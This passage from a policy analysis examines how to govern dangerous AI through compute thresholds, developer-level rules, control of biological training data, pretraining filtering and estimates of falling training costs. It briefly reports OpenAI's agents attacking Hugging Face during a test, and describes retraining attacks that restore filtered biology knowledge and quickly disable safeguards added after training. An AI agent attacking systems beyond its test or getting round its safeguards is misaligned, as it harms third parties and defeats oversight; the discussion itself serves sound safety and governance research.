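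A compute threshold can be used to identify the most advanced models of the day, whose abilities nobody has seen before, or every model with some known dangerous ability. The same number can serve both purposes only for a short time.

Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^26 FLOP and produces the first model with a certain dangerous capability. If better methods cut the compute needed for that capability threefold a year, the low end of the estimates that Barnett cites, a developer will need only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later. If the largest runs meanwhile grow fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler report for the years since 2010, they will reach 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP. A regulator who starts with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then have to raise it 64-fold to keep up with the largest runs, or lower it 27-fold to keep covering the dangerous capability. Those two thresholds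 differ by a factor of about 1,700.

If the threshold stays fixed, the law will cover models that aren't dangerous and miss some that are. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26, with more added each year than the year before. Many of these will be ordinary products by then. The lower-compute version of the dangerous model in the example is below both thresholds. Training it would take about 1,100 H100s for a hundred days, few enough for a satellite survey to miss.

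The governments that want to change the EU's compute threshold want to raise it. A higher threshold would fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models, and would save the AI Office a lot of work. It would also no longer cover capabilities that now take less compute to develop. A draft treaty sets a lower threshold and would ban training above 10^24 FLOP.

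Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Regulators would look at the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures that could include tests for specific dangers. This would keep the workload predictable and depend less on compute. It still wouldn't work for a danger that has spread to many models. If 40 per cent of models could help someone make a pathogen, a rule for the top 10 per cent would leave out at least three quarters of them.

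### Regulating companies instead of models

Another proposal is to regulate AI developers rather than individual models. A law would select developers by revenue or research spending and cover everything they train and run. Nobody would have to decide which FLOP to count, and a large developer would stay covered if it adopted a new training method. The law would also suit dangers that don't come from any single training run. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the failures were in how OpenAI isolated and monitored agents during a test, and controls of that kind depend more on the company than on the model.

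California and Illinois partly regulate companies' conduct by requiring large developers to manage risks from internal use of their models. But developers must meet a revenue test as well as the compute threshold, which narrows the laws. A developer with $400 million in revenue and a model trained on 10^27 FLOP would be exempt from the risk framework and the Illinois audits.

Revenue is also a poor sign of what a developer can build. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing has no revenue, and a government laboratory may have none either. Research spending would be a better test for the well-funded laboratory, though harder for outsiders to check. Neither measure helps with a small group that can train a dangerous model cheaply, because both are meant to exempt small groups. A company test therefore solves the problem of ordinary models crossing the threshold but still misses dangerous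 models that fall below it.

### What the repeal of the US order changed

Trump's repeal ended the duty to tell the federal government about training runs, including planned ones. It did not make the runs smaller or harder to find. In July 2024 there was no officially reported model above 10^26 FLOP, and two years later there were several. The data centres for such runs kept growing and remained visible to satellites.

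California's law came into force more than eleven months later and replaced only part of this. National Law Review lists six main duties under the law, and none requires a developer to announce a training run in advance. State officials may therefore first learn of a model from the report its developer publishes at release, or from a quarterly summary if the developer is large and already uses the model internally. The EU requires early notice, but only for models that a provider intends to offer there.

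The repeal is evidence of how easily a president can end a reporting requirement set by executive order. The government can lose its right to be told what large training runs are for, even if the runs stay easy to detect for years. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, and the state laws are statutes, but Congress has yet to pass a similar one. The repeal is weaker evidence about whether the threshold worked, because the order lasted less than fifteen months and hardly any model came near the general threshold in that time.

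The repeal also ended the 10^23 threshold for biological models, and the state laws, which start at 10^26, do not replace it. Hooker notes that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had used six times that much compute without any obvious increase in danger, and that a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

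## Biological data and the difficulty of governing AI through its training data

The repealed US threshold for biological models was set by the number of computing operations used in training, but a government could instead try to control the data these models depend on. Today's AI systems need so much data that a developer without it should be unable to build them, however many chips it has. But a government can't withhold most kinds of data, because everyone who wants the data already has it or can easily collect it.

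### Web text compared with chips

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens of text. At four bytes per token, which is typical of English, that is 132 terabytes, which fits on five 30-terabyte hard drives. If storage costs $25 per terabyte, the drives cost $3,750. Colossus 2 cost about $32,500 per H100-equivalent, about nine times as much as the drives. Anyone with a 10-gigabit connection could copy the text in 30 hours.

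Web text has none of the four properties that make chips governable. It can fit on five hard drives in a drawer, so it is harder to detect than a data center with cooling towers. Any number of developers can use the same text at once, as Sastry and colleagues note, and a government that seizes one copy achieves nothing unless it finds all the others too. The text comes from millions of websites, whose owners can block the programs that collect pages but cannot remove pages already collected.

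An inspector could count the tokens in a training dataset, but the count is a poor guide to what a model will learn. Unlike H100 chips, which are interchangeable, two documents of the same length may have nothing in common, so the inspector couldn't tell from the count whether the data included a thousand papers on virology.

Developers can also replace missing data with the output of other models, but they have no comparable way to make more chips. For example, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the training data for the openly released version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, included 2.78 billion natural proteins, and synthetic data brought the total to 3.15 billion sequences.

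### What the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

The case for controlling data is much stronger in biology. Good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a chapter in a National Academies report. Producing new datasets takes laboratories and expertise, and only a small part of biological data could help someone make a dangerous virus. Some developers have already left such data out of their models' training.

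Evo 2 is a DNA model that the Arc Institute, Nvidia and several universities released in February 2025. It predicts the next letter of a genome much as a language model predicts the next token. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues estimate its training compute at 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twenty times the former biological threshold of 10^23.

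The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants. They intended to publish everything about the model and did not want this to spread the ability to design human viruses.

The developers' tests suggest that the exclusion worked on the model as released. One test measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters the model is choosing among at each position. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random scores 4, and a lower score is better. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the genomes of the excluded viruses. The developers also compared the model's ratings of mutated proteins with laboratory measurements of how well the mutants function. For bacterial and human proteins, the ratings were about as good as those of the best comparable models, but for proteins of human viruses they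 did not correlate with the measurements. When testers tried to make the model produce proteins of human viruses, the results were effectively random.

The model did much better with bacteriophages, which the developers had kept in the training data. These viruses infect only bacteria and might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post marking the model's publication in *Nature*, reports that 16 of 285 phage designs worked in the laboratory after researchers trained the model further on related phages. The contrast is good evidence that what a model can do with a kind of virus depends heavily on training data about it.

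For the open version of ESM3, the developers removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. As a result, the model did noticeably worse on virus-related tests, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). The largest version of ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, is not public.

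Other developers don't have to follow these exclusions, and viral genomes are in public databases. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viral genomes, 0.2 per cent of them from viruses that infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models whose training data also include sequences from human pathogens. Both teams consider the risk low, the second because its models analyse sequences and don't generate new ones. They may well be right, but each team was judging its own work.

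Even Evo 2's safety depends on how scarce the data excluded from its training are. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training may get around the exclusion, and a later test, summarised by Bloomfield and colleagues, found that further training restored some of the missing ability. The developers cannot prevent this because the model's parameters are public.

### Graded access to pathogen data

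Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the most dangerous data before any developer has them. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from the data. A group that overlaps with Bloomfield's proposes similar controls in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general at a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

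| Level | Examples of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All biological data not listed below | Open |
| 1 | Genomes, proteins and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | Data on which species a virus can infect, how it survives outside a host and how it escapes detection, for viral families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must prove who they are |
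| 3 | Data on transmission, severity and resistance to immunity or drugs, for viral families likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on virus variants that are more dangerous than the natural forms, for families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

Level 0 would cover nearly all data. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with framework co-author Jassi Pannu, estimates that only 1 per cent of data would face restrictions.

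At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system where they would run their programs on the data. The data would stay inside, and staff would check the results before they left. Researchers who trained a model there on highly hazardous data would not be allowed to take its parameters out. England's OpenSAFELY gives researchers access to health records this way, but nobody has shown that this works for large AI training runs. It would also need a lot of secure computing power, which Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for. Controlling the data would then depend partly on controlling the chips that process them.

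Some of the other protections are not ready either. A hidden watermark could help officials trace a leaked dataset to its source, but it is hard to make one that survives editing or laboratory work. The authors also say that it may be impossible to hide data from the researchers who work with it.

An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules. Laboratories would classify their data before collecting them, using criteria such as the viral family and the amount of data. Local or regional committees would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, the board would review the most worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that companies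 currently do not have to deposit privately funded data in national repositories and are responsible for securing the data themselves.

This design takes advantage of the fact that pathogen data, like chips, come from comparatively few producers. Laboratories need money, equipment and biosafety approval to make the relevant measurements, so a regulator could find most of those that can. Once the measurements exist, however, they are as easy to hide and copy as any other data. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters and takes up less space than a photograph. As Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, nobody can recall high-risk data once they are on the open web.

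For the same reason, Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the rules only to new data. Level 1 covers the kind of sequences that Evo 2's developers left out of its training data, a great many of which are already public. The framework can therefore do little about models trained on existing sequences. It could do more if a dangerous model needs the results of future experiments at levels 3 and 4.

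Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs more than a genome to predict how easily a virus will spread or how ill it will make people, because living cells are too complicated. They concede that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses function, and that their framework would need revision if models could generalise well enough from large amounts of sequence data. A better learning method could therefore make restricted data less important even if nobody leaked them.

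Another objection concerns public health. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, examines how the rules would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help once officials have recognised the outbreak, but scientists also need to share data before then. Data released during an emergency also stay public afterwards, so each large outbreak would permanently remove some of the most relevant data from the controls.

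Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that every country with significant biological research would also have to adopt similar rules. They think this is achievable because no country gains from the spread of such capabilities. Governments also want to make data easier to use. The White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI systems on huge scientific datasets. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd 2026) proposes managed access partly because US biological data are scattered among incompatible collections, which holds back innovation. Managed access could serve both security and innovation, but a system that brings more data together also exposes more data to theft.

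NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would restrict the models instead, with stricter checks on users of riskier tools. This can work when a developer runs the model on its own servers, but it can't work for Evo 2, which people have downloaded more than 100,000 times.

### Filtering hazardous text before training

A developer can also remove hazardous text from an otherwise ordinary collection. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best public test of this. It examined whether a language model trained without text on certain biology topics would remain ignorant of them after its parameters became public and anyone could retrain it.

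The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. One used the unfiltered text and the others used filtered versions. By the formula C = 6ND, each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly 400 times less than V4-Pro.

The filter first searched every document for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. About 92 per cent of the web documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The stricter version of the filter removed all the others. In a milder version, a small AI model examined the flagged documents in the final 50 billion tokens of training and restored those it judged harmless, so the filter removed 5 per cent of the documents in that part instead of 9. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for training.

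The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the questions right, when random guessing would get 25. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that models could answer without reading them, and also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

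The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly disabled the safeguards added after training.

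O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, far too little computing for a compute threshold or a satellite survey to detect. They suggest that the main obstacle would be getting good hazardous text. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to produce. That cost could stop an individual, but a company or a state could easily afford it, since it is only about 3 per cent of the $7 million that Heim and Koessler gave as the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run.

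Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant summary. This matters more now that AI systems routinely search the web, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without help. Additional safeguards reduced the problem, but none of the defences withstood every combination of attacks.

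It is uncertain how well these results apply to the largest models. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens does not reason well, and a stronger one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that the filter leaves in. The questions also test factual knowledge, not the laboratory skill needed to make a weapon. Still, the experiment supports filtering as a cheap precaution for a developer who plans to publish a model. Filtering is much weaker as a way to govern other developers, because they can train on the same web text without the filter.

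### What disclosure rules reveal

A government could at least require developers to say what data they used. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, however much compute the training used. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, asks for the main public datasets, the types of licensed, user and synthetic data, and the websites that supplied the most text. It asks large providers to list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content.

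Such a summary helps a newspaper find out whether a company used its articles, but it helps much less with dangerous capabilities. Providers state the amount of text only in broad ranges, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens. A list of domains may show that a developer collected pages from a site with virology papers, but not which papers the developer kept. In the template, providers describe how they removed illegal content, but virology papers are legal. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering hazardous material, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result.

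A provider must publish the summary by the time it puts the model on the EU market, when training is over. The rule does not forbid any data. It covers only general-purpose models, which in the Commission's guidelines means models that generate language, images or video, so a DNA model such as Evo 2 probably falls outside it. Companies and governments that train models for their own use do not have to publish a summary. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that outsiders cannot judge what a model might be able to do when its training data is closed in this way.

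Evo 2's developers disclosed far more than any law requires. They published the whole training dataset, OpenGenome2, so anyone can check that the viruses are missing. The dataset contains 8.8 trillion letters, which at one byte each fit on a single hard drive, and people have downloaded it more than 48,000 times. If someone later discovered that part of it was dangerous, no one could get the copies back. A confidential inspection by a regulator would avoid this problem, but the regulator would need a way to confirm that the developer had trained on the data it showed.

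### When data can be withheld

The safety margin for compute has a counterpart for data:

M_data = D_needed / D_free

D_needed is the amount of a certain kind of data that a capability requires. D_free is the amount an actor can download, buy, steal, generate or measure without anyone stopping it. For a model trained on web text, the ratio of D_needed to D_free is at most about 1 for anyone who can afford a few hard drives. Training takes an enormous amount of text, but this gives a regulator no control because the text is so easy to get. A small dataset can be a better control point than the entire web if only a few laboratories hold it and no other data can replace it.

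New measurements of dangerous virus variants come closest to this. Few producers collect such data, they can classify it before collecting it, and there may be no good substitute for it. Developers of other specialised models may also depend on unpublished data, such as measurements from a company's own factories, but the company already has commercial reasons to keep that data secret, so a regulator adds little. Published genomes no longer qualify, even though they cost a great deal to produce, because only the first owner had to pay for them.

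Even where data are scarce enough to control, more efficient learning methods weaken that control. If a new method needs only a tenth as many measurements, someone who has stolen a tenth of a restricted dataset has enough. It might also let an actor run a modest number of experiments instead of obtaining a large laboratory's results. A regulator could respond by restricting smaller datasets, but that would affect many more scientists and come too late for datasets previously considered too small to restrict.

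## The falling cost of matching an earlier model

Better learning methods weaken controls on compute as well as data. A developer who can reproduce a model with a tenth of the compute needs a tenth of the chips and is harder to find. The protection from needing large training runs therefore depends on how long a capability continues to require them after somebody first achieves it.

### GPT-4's level since 2023

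GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) examines how much less compute later models needed to reach the same levels of capability.

Models from different years are hard to compare because benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, soon become too easy to tell good models apart. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. They assumed that

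score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

They then divided the scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band they started with the earliest model whose training compute was known, added each later model that used less compute than any before it, and fitted a line through them. In the band from 1.4 to 1.7, which includes GPT-4's level, the compute required fell about tenfold a year.

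This figure depends heavily on which capability band is used. In the band from 1.3 to 1.6, the fall was 300-fold a year. Moving the band by 0.1 units, which is about two months of progress for the best models, changed the rate by a factor of 30. Across all the bands, the rate ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The bands are also so wide that a later model can look more efficient just because it is weaker. By the paper's estimate of how capability grows with compute, a model at the bottom of a band needs about a sixth of the compute of one at the top, even if both use the same methods. Ho and colleagues consider the method unreliable and use it only to check their main result.

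Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got a similar figure from different scores in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used an index that averages ten benchmarks, on which GPT-4 scores 21.5, and counted every model that scored at least 20. Of the 51 models that qualified, he used eight to estimate the trend. The compute needed to reach that score fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or about 150-fold in total. If the trend starts at 10^25 FLOP, it ends near 7 × 10^22, which 19 H100s could perform in a hundred days.

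The original run would have needed about 2,900. A satellite survey could find that many only with luck, and it has no chance of finding 19. But a model that matches GPT-4's score may not match GPT-4 at everything. Scher notes that the index gives a lot of weight to recent benchmarks and to tasks in which a model uses software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. This makes GPT-4 look weaker than it was, and so easier to match.

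### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60

Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, although part of that fall comes from better data. In an early study of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that such results depend on the performance level chosen. Early models can reach an easy level with a little more compute, which makes better methods seem to matter little, but they might need enormous amounts to reach a hard level, which makes better methods seem to explain almost all of the improvement.

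The best-known figure for language models, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, starting from a scaling law for prediction error:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the error, N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the error that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. To account for better methods, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year of release, so a 2020 model counts as larger than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters. Their fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months.

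This result concerns pre-training, the main training run on large amounts of text. It does not account for improvements from later fine-tuning or for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that because of this assumption, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. A co-author of the 2024 paper concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the objection may be devastating.

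For their main estimate in 2025, Ho and colleagues used the capability scale and the equation

C = k ln F + b

F is the training compute, k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in size but were trained the same way. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. With k from the LLaMA 2 family alone, the factor is 4, and with k from LLaMA 3.1, it is 20. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. They left out models known to be distilled, but including those models gave a factor of about 5.

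Scher instead estimated catch-up progress, his term for how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once one developer has reached it. He repeated the procedure he used for GPT-4's level at other levels of the index. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weights for each level was 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60. He deliberately included distilled models because developers who are catching up will normally use existing models to help train their own.

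A few unusual models can distort this method. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to score 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also reached that level with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. Fitting a line through the two means counting a difference between companies as a week's progress, and at this level Scher's fit gives an absurd rate of 30,000-fold a year. After a critic objected, Scher removed Grok 3 and another model that had used a great deal of compute. The weighted average fell to 44-fold a year but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is more trustworthy. Scher expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. The critic's forecast implied about 13-fold.

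| Estimate | What it measures | Distillation | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Compute for a given prediction error, 2012 to 2023 | Not considered | 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute for a given capability, from the most capable models | Excluded | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Scher | Least compute that reached a given benchmark score, 2023 to 2025 | Included | 16× to 60× |

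*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures from different sources, all between 3-fold and 4-fold a year. One is based on the price of running a model rather than the compute used to train it, so the figures agree less than they seem to. Epoch AI's review of the literature ends with a personal guess of 10-fold a year for all training, including fine-tuning, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

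Catch-up progress is the right measure for a group that wants to copy a dangerous capability, because the group can use anything that already exists. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute it needs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model, but the group doesn't have to repeat that training. It does need access to the larger model's outputs, which a developer can refuse. A group without access should expect a rate of progress below Scher's.

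Higher running costs offset some of the saving in training compute. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about a tenth of the compute it used for Qwen2.5-72B, which it had released seven and a half months earlier. The newer model does better on benchmarks but costs more to run because it writes many more tokens before it answers. Scher does not think this matters much for catastrophic risks. He cites a paper in which language models developed cyberattacks for about $24 per success, a small sum for anyone who seriously wants to do harm.

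### How long a safety margin lasts

Each estimate gives a value for g, the factor by which the required compute falls every year, and so a time t until a safety margin M is gone:

t = ln(M) / ln(g)

Suppose training a model with a certain capability takes 10^25 FLOP, and a group can use 10^23 FLOP undisturbed, which is what 29 H100s perform in a hundred days. The group would then need 100 times as much computing power as it can use undisturbed.

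Cheaper chips shorten this time for a group with a fixed budget. At the two-year doubling that Pilz and colleagues report for 2006 to 2021, the computing speed a dollar buys grows by a factor h of about 1.41 a year, and the formula becomes

t = ln(M) / (ln(g) + ln(h))

| Annual fall in compute needed | Time until a margin of 100 is gone | With cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
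| 6× | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 16× | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

Cheaper chips take a year off the longest time but only about a month off the shortest. Specialisation, such as calculating with shorter numbers, has also improved chips by up to another factor of ten. A one-off gain of that size would reduce a margin of 100 to 10 and halve each of the times in the middle column. Prices matter only to a group that is short of money. For a group trying to hide a building, the amount of computation per watt matters.

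The time left depends more on g than on M, so a regulator would learn more about it from a better estimate of algorithmic progress than from a more exact count of chips. The formula also assumes a steady fall, but a single discovery could use up most of a margin at once.

Training costs have fallen in the past at rates similar to the lower ones in the table. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Improvements in chips and methods together cut the cost at least 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match the model for a tenth of that, which would be a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

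### The access effect and the performance effect

The same improvements also help the developers who are already ahead. Pilz and colleagues write that falling costs have an access effect, which lets more actors reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets every actor reach a higher level with the same spending.

They illustrate this with three kinds of actor and an unspecified "Capability X". At first nobody can train a model that has it. As methods and chips improve, a developer with a very large budget trains one first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and finally an individual or a small research group. By then, the large developer has moved on to something better.

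On the 2025 capability scale, a large developer with a hundredfold advantage in compute leads by roughly 0.77 units (k × ln(100), with k at 0.168) if both sides use equally good methods. That is about the distance between GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3. Large developers have been raising their spending faster than everyone else, and they no longer publish many of their methods. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4. Both trends increase the lead, and secrecy also slows the access effect until the methods leak or somebody else discovers them.

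Governments can therefore expect most new dangerous capabilities to appear first at a few large companies they already know about. This gives them warning but no lasting control, because a large developer's next model doesn't make its previous one more expensive to match. Pilz and colleagues call the time before a dangerous capability spreads the critical period.

The period is useful only if somebody notices the dangerous ability. Developers may miss it if they do not test for it rigorously, and some abilities may come to light only after the public is using the model. If the period lasts 1.7 years and testers take six months to recognise the danger, 1.2 years are left. The developer also has to tell someone who can act, and must not publish the model's parameters, because publishing them would end the period immediately.

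Lawmaking can easily take longer than that. Many duties in Illinois's AI law take effect about 18 months after the governor signed it. A margin of 100 lasts about as long at 16-fold progress with cheaper chips, and the 18 months don't include the time the legislature needed to write the law. A government that waits for a dangerous capability to appear before drafting rules will probably be too late unless progress is near the slow end of the estimates.

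The value of a large developer's lead depends largely on whether a defence exists. In cybersecurity, the developer could use its better model to find weaknesses in software before attackers with weaker models do, and a year may be enough to repair many of them. Defence is harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very good protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a slightly weaker one. For such cases they suggest making it harder to act on what a model provides, by controlling laboratory equipment or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Governments can prepare these measures before any model is dangerous, and the measures keep working after the critical period has ended.

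A developer's lead matters less if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute gains almost nothing on that task, while everyone else catches up. If helping to make a pathogen has a similar ceiling, the best models will eventually have no advantage that their owners could use for defence, though the owners can still run more copies.

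Some specialised models give no warning time. According to Pilz and colleagues, the first version of AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train. One H100 could do that much computation in three days. If a narrow biological model of that size were dangerous, small groups could copy it as soon as they learned the method.

If large developers agreed to pause in response to a danger, they would not discover worse capabilities, but the cost of matching existing models would keep falling and smaller developers would come closer to the frontier. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect a pause to work only while few actors have access to the dangerous capability. A longer pause would need worldwide coordination and strict oversight of compute.

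### Improvements that work best at large scale

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by putting older components back into a small modern language model, one or several at a time, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped: multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over a design from before 2017, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. Even after adding improvements from other studies, such as better data, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, compared with the 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold for the same period.

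They then compared designs at several sizes. Until 2017 many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Transformers, which can relate all the tokens in a passage to one another directly, have since replaced them. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

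When the estimate is extended to 2023 training budgets, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in the paper's trend, this one change accounts for a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of text, which also matters more in larger runs, contributed another 3.7-fold. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, and multiplying the three gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Measured in logarithms, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88 per cent of that gain.

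Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have benefited much more from algorithmic progress than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have made training only about 20 times more efficient in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain the researchers attribute to better chips. This seems to help compute governance, since a small group could not expect its costs to fall as fast as the headline figures suggest.

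However, 10^16 FLOP is so little compute that one H100 performs it in 25 seconds, and the slow progress at that scale applies to people who train toy models. Four H100s would take about 93 days to perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale at which the paper estimates a 3,360-fold gain. A group with a few dozen chips is small compared with OpenAI, but it can easily train at scales where the paper's estimated gains are large.

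The result is also less reassuring about capabilities that need a lot of compute, because the transformer saved more compute at the lower error level than at the higher one. If other improvements work the same way, then even if matching a very large old model still takes more compute than a small group can get, the amount needed falls by a greater factor than it does for a small model.

But followers cannot repeat the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, because GPT-4 was already a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues show that the rate of progress depends heavily on the starting point. In their series of ever larger models of a current design, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, while the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A high rate of progress since 2012 therefore does not guarantee that today's models will become cheaper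 to match at the same rate.

The observed falls since 2023 must have other causes. Epoch AI's review attributes much of them to better training data, including synthetic text and distillation, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Nobody has established whether those savings depend on scale. Epoch AI also points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 budgets are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The paper by Gundlach and colleagues is good evidence that progress has been uneven, but its figures are a weak basis for estimating how much compute a particular group would save today.

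If the largest gains appear only in large runs, researchers with little compute may also fail to recognise a good method when they find one. They can still copy it once someone else has tested it at scale and published it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that restrictions on compute might also slow algorithmic progress, which would make safety margins last longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. A legal cap on the size of training runs would give them a strong reason to look for methods that work well in runs under the cap.

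## GPT-5 and open-weight models: capability beyond one large training run

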